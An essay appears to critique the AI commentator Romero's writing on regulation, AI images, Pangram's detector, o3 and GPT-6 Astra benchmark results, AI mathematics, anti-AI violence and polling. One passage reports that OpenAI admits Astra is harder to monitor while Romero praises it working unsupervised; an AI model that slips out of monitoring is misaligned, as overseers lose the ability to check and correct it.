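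Romero has said less about what governments should do. In *85 Things I've Learned About AI*, Romero (2025) wrote that "AI requires regulation, but not at the expense of innovation," and that innovation should not come at the expense of human well-being. Few people would disagree, but the difficult cases are those in which innovation and well-being conflict. He is more specific about children, wanting a higher minimum age for AI apps and a still higher one for apps that flirt or take part in erotic role-play. He also recommends treating AI as a "normal" technology rather than one that will bring apocalypse or utopia, a view he takes from the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan.

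A month earlier, Romero (2025) had been angrier. In *I'm Losing All Trust in the AI Industry*, he accused the industry of neglecting a handful of urgent problems, though he said he could be wrong and only wanted to start a conversation. The website Conffab reprinted his opening with a comment from someone broadly optimistic about language models but worried about copyright and energy use.

### Pictures and prose made by AI

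Romero used to illustrate his articles with AI. His essay on Hinton, for example, opened with a Midjourney image of a Doomsday Clock. In June 2024 he announced in The Algorithmic Bridge that he would stop. He called himself a hypocrite for criticising writers who used ChatGPT while he found "half-baked excuses" to do much the same with pictures.

He still approved of using generated pictures privately and objected only to public use, especially when he was making money from it. He promised not to criticise other newsletter writers who used them, because Substack is a place for writing, but said he would criticise the practice on websites for artists. He thought public use might become acceptable if AI companies offered artists better partnerships.

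Romero said he was resolving an inner conflict, not taking a moral side. That is hard to accept, since he also wrote that using the images publicly was "not okay". Dropping his complaint about ChatGPT would have been just as consistent. His remark about partnerships suggests that his real objection was to how AI companies treat artists.

Two years later he was much more willing to judge other people. In July 2026, Substack added a tool from the detection company Pangram that lets any user scan a post for a percentage score of AI use, 404 Media reported. Romero welcomed it in *On Substack-Pangram Partnership* (2026). He was willing to have some writers, including himself, falsely accused if that rid the platform of "slop", or careless AI-generated content. Detectors had already flagged his own work by mistake.

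Pangram estimates that its detector wrongly flags one human text in 24,000 and misses about one AI text in 300. If the errors were random, someone who published 147 pieces in a year, as Romero did in 2024, would have about a 0.6% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once that year. Romero told readers not to rely on the company's figures and doubted that the tool was quite that good.

Critics of the partnership say even one mistake can do serious harm. Alice Lemee, a ghostwriter quoted by 404 Media, said a single false accusation could damage a writer's reputation almost irreversibly. glottalstop asked in *Why I feel icky about the Substack/Pangram partnership* whether any error rate is low enough for a platform that depends on writers, most of them unpaid.

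Romero replied that Substack punishes nobody, because readers get some information and make up their own minds, and writers can turn the tool off. He endorsed the legal principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, but said it didn't apply here. Yet he also hoped that fear of public shame would deter people from publishing AI writing. If a high score is shameful enough to do that, it will also hurt writers who get one by mistake.

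He was more careful about what Pangram's scores mean. They don't show how or why a writer used AI, so he warned readers against becoming a mob that makes "absolute accusations about relative crimes". Still, he saw a score of 74% as a sign that the writer had taken less care than one who scored zero. One reader replied that this kind of gatekeeping shuts out people with little free time or with disabilities that make typing hard. Romero had dismissed the charge of elitism in one line of the post, so he had no real answer to this objection.

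### From o3 to GPT-6 Astra

Romero's opinion of the models changed most sharply in December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. o3 resolved 71.7% of the tasks in a software engineering test, up from a previous best of 51.8%. It also solved about a quarter of FrontierMath, a set of problems that can take professional mathematicians hours or days. "My priors won't survive this reckoning," he wrote in The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI o3 Model Is a Message From the Future* (2024). Three days later, in *8 Insights to Make Sense of OpenAI o3* (2024), he said that only AlphaGo in 2016 and GPT-3 in 2020 had surprised him as much.

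The result Romero cared about most was o3's score of 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. François Chollet, who created the test, reported that o3 scored 75.7% at the test's normal spending limit and needed 172 times as much computing to reach 87.5% (quoted in Willison, 2024).

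Romero joked about the cost in a note but left out the lower score. He also contrasted o3 with earlier leading systems that developers had adapted to the test, although OpenAI had trained o3 on the test's public practice puzzles. He wrote in his notes that OpenAI used the public evaluation set, but Chollet said it was semi-private. None of this undermines Romero's main conclusion. Chollet, who had more reason than most to be sceptical, also said that people would have to revise their intuitions about AI.

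By July 2026 the puzzles had been replaced by games in ARC-AGI-3, where the player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Romero (2026) called this scandalously bad, because people reliably scored above 90%, and scandalously good, because the previous GPT model had scored only 0.43%. He thought the new model could already figure out how a game worked and mainly lacked the memory and planning to finish it, so better supporting software would help more than greater intelligence.

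He was largely right. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described letting the model keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry only its own notes forward and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Romero had said in July that extending the trend, "the way the AI guys like to do", would put models near the top of the test by the end of the year, and they got there in two months.

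A reader of the July post objected that even a perfect score would prove little, since developers can always train a model on many similar games. ARC Prize offers some evidence against this. Astra wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. It seems to have worked out the games more than remembered them, although practice on similar games may have helped.

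Romero had also written in July that there would be no AGI until models had mastered every version of ARC-AGI, and perhaps not even then. By September he had lost interest in tests. In *GPT-6 Astra*, Romero (2026) wrote that "the only benchmark left is reality," and he now wanted to know whether the model would raise global GDP by 5% or 10% that year, end poverty or write a passable literary essay. The GDP question fits poorly with his July post, in which he mocked AI companies for defining AGI in economic terms, on the grounds that "any construction crane" can do economically relevant work. He can reasonably say that intelligence and importance are different, but a critic could just as reasonably accuse him of moving the goalposts.

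He thought so little would change because "the world moves at the speed of meat". However clever an AI is, people must understand its advice, agree to it and reorganise their work around it, which he expected to take many years. He had similarly written in 2025 that once intelligence stopped being the bottleneck, society and bureaucracy would take its place.

He also praised Astra for working for days "without supervision", which others saw as a danger. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Reacción a "OpenAI’s new Astra model"*, the AI researcher Ramon López de Mántaras dismissed talk of AGI as marketing but pointed out that OpenAI itself admits Astra is harder to monitor, an admission Romero doesn't mention in his post.

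His longest treatment of the subject, *The Month AI Conquered Math* (Romero, 2026), came out a month before Astra's release. The 10,000-word piece covers a series of results, including the disproof of the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture by Anthropic's Fable. He argued that AI succeeded at mathematics early because a computer can check the answers. A training program can reward the model each time it solves a problem, whereas nobody can grade an essay as clearly.

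He also thought that AI could solve problems but not pose interesting new ones. He cited Noam Brown of OpenAI, who said that Astra wasn't building new branches of mathematics, and a paper in which a DeepMind researcher argued that language models can reason from premises but not invent them. Romero acknowledged in a note that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who had joined OpenAI, regarded this sort of argument as moving the goalposts. Kai Williams, a writer who had just interviewed a group of mathematicians, commented under the post that some of them expected AI to take over the more abstract work fairly quickly too. Romero also wrote that AI fails at other kinds of work only because "it doesn't have the right data yet", which makes the limit sound temporary.

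His argument about understanding was better supported. The mathematician Akhil Mathew told Fortune (2026) that current models provide the "how" without the "why". But Romero also claimed that if nobody understands a proof, "nothing happens", which is too strong because engineers can use a faster algorithm without following the proof that it works. People can also lose out before anyone has understood a result, like the doctoral student Romero imagines, who discovers that Astra has solved the problem he had spent 18 months on.

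### Violence and public anger

In spring 2026 Romero wrote about violence by people who wanted AI stopped. A 20-year-old man had allegedly thrown a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. A week earlier someone had fired 13 shots at the house of an Indianapolis councilman who supported a data centre, and left a note opposing such projects. Nobody was hurt in either attack. In *AI Will Be Met With Violence*, published in The Algorithmic Bridge, Romero condemned both attacks and explained why he feared more. Data centres are harder to destroy than the looms the Luddites smashed in the 1810s, because they have guards, fences and duplicates of everything inside. He therefore expected anger to shift to people, as it had in 1812 when a Luddite shot the mill owner William Horsfall. He thought the danger would become acute if large numbers of people felt "that they have no place in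 the future".

He blamed the industry's leaders for making this worse by repeatedly announcing that the products they were still building would destroy jobs. But warnings also give workers and governments time to prepare, and keeping quiet would not save any jobs. His examples don't fit the explanation well either. He says most of the violence so far had links to the AI safety movement, whose main fear is catastrophe, and he describes no attacker who had lost work to AI.

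The evidence for wider public anger is much stronger. *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data* (Romero, 2026) collects surveys from more than a dozen sources. Gallup found that 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area. In Virginia, the share of voters comfortable with one nearby fell from 69% in 2023 to 35% in 2026. Pew found that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, and only 10% were more excited than concerned.

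Romero was less careful when he summarised the numbers. He described a Morning Consult poll as showing growing support for a nationwide ban on data centres, but he states in his own entry for it that the question was about a ban near people's communities. He reported a net swing of about 40 points in a Change Research poll in which support fell from 51% to about 25% and opposition rose from 26% to 65%. The usual calculation gives about 65 points, so his figure made his case look weaker than it was.

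Romero argued that AI spread too quickly for Americans to form a balanced opinion, and that the industry's "unfortunate messaging" was the primary cause of the backlash. Earlier in the same post, he had admitted that the polls could not show causation. The messaging theory is plausible, but electricity bills and local building projects could explain much of the same data. He was also cautious about the political effects, calling the 2026 midterm elections the first real test of whether the anger would affect votes. After the elections, the AI policy publication Transformer judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

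### His forecasts

Romero publishes a list of predictions every December. In *20 Predictions for AI in 2026*, Romero (2025) said he preferred safe predictions and that his record was "not bad". He promised to be more specific so that readers could hold him to account, but only paying subscribers can see the predictions or how he scored those from the previous year.

Some forecasts in his free writing can be checked. In *GPT-5*, Romero (2024) rejected a Business Insider report that GPT-5 would arrive in mid-2024. He reasoned that October was the earliest realistic date because OpenAI was still training the model in March and had needed about six months to prepare GPT-4 after training. He expected GPT-4.5 or something like it that summer and GPT-5 after the November election, most likely around OpenAI's developer conference that month.

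He was right to doubt the report. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, which roughly fits the first half of his forecast. But GPT-4.5 did not appear until February 2025, and GPT-5 came out that August, nine months after his preferred date. He had also hedged by arguing that the names were arbitrary and that OpenAI could call either model by the other's name.

He did better with a prediction from December 2022, three days after ChatGPT came out. He suggested that language models might develop a recognisable style and that this might make their writing identifiable, which is how Pangram's detector works. He quotes the prediction in his post on Pangram.
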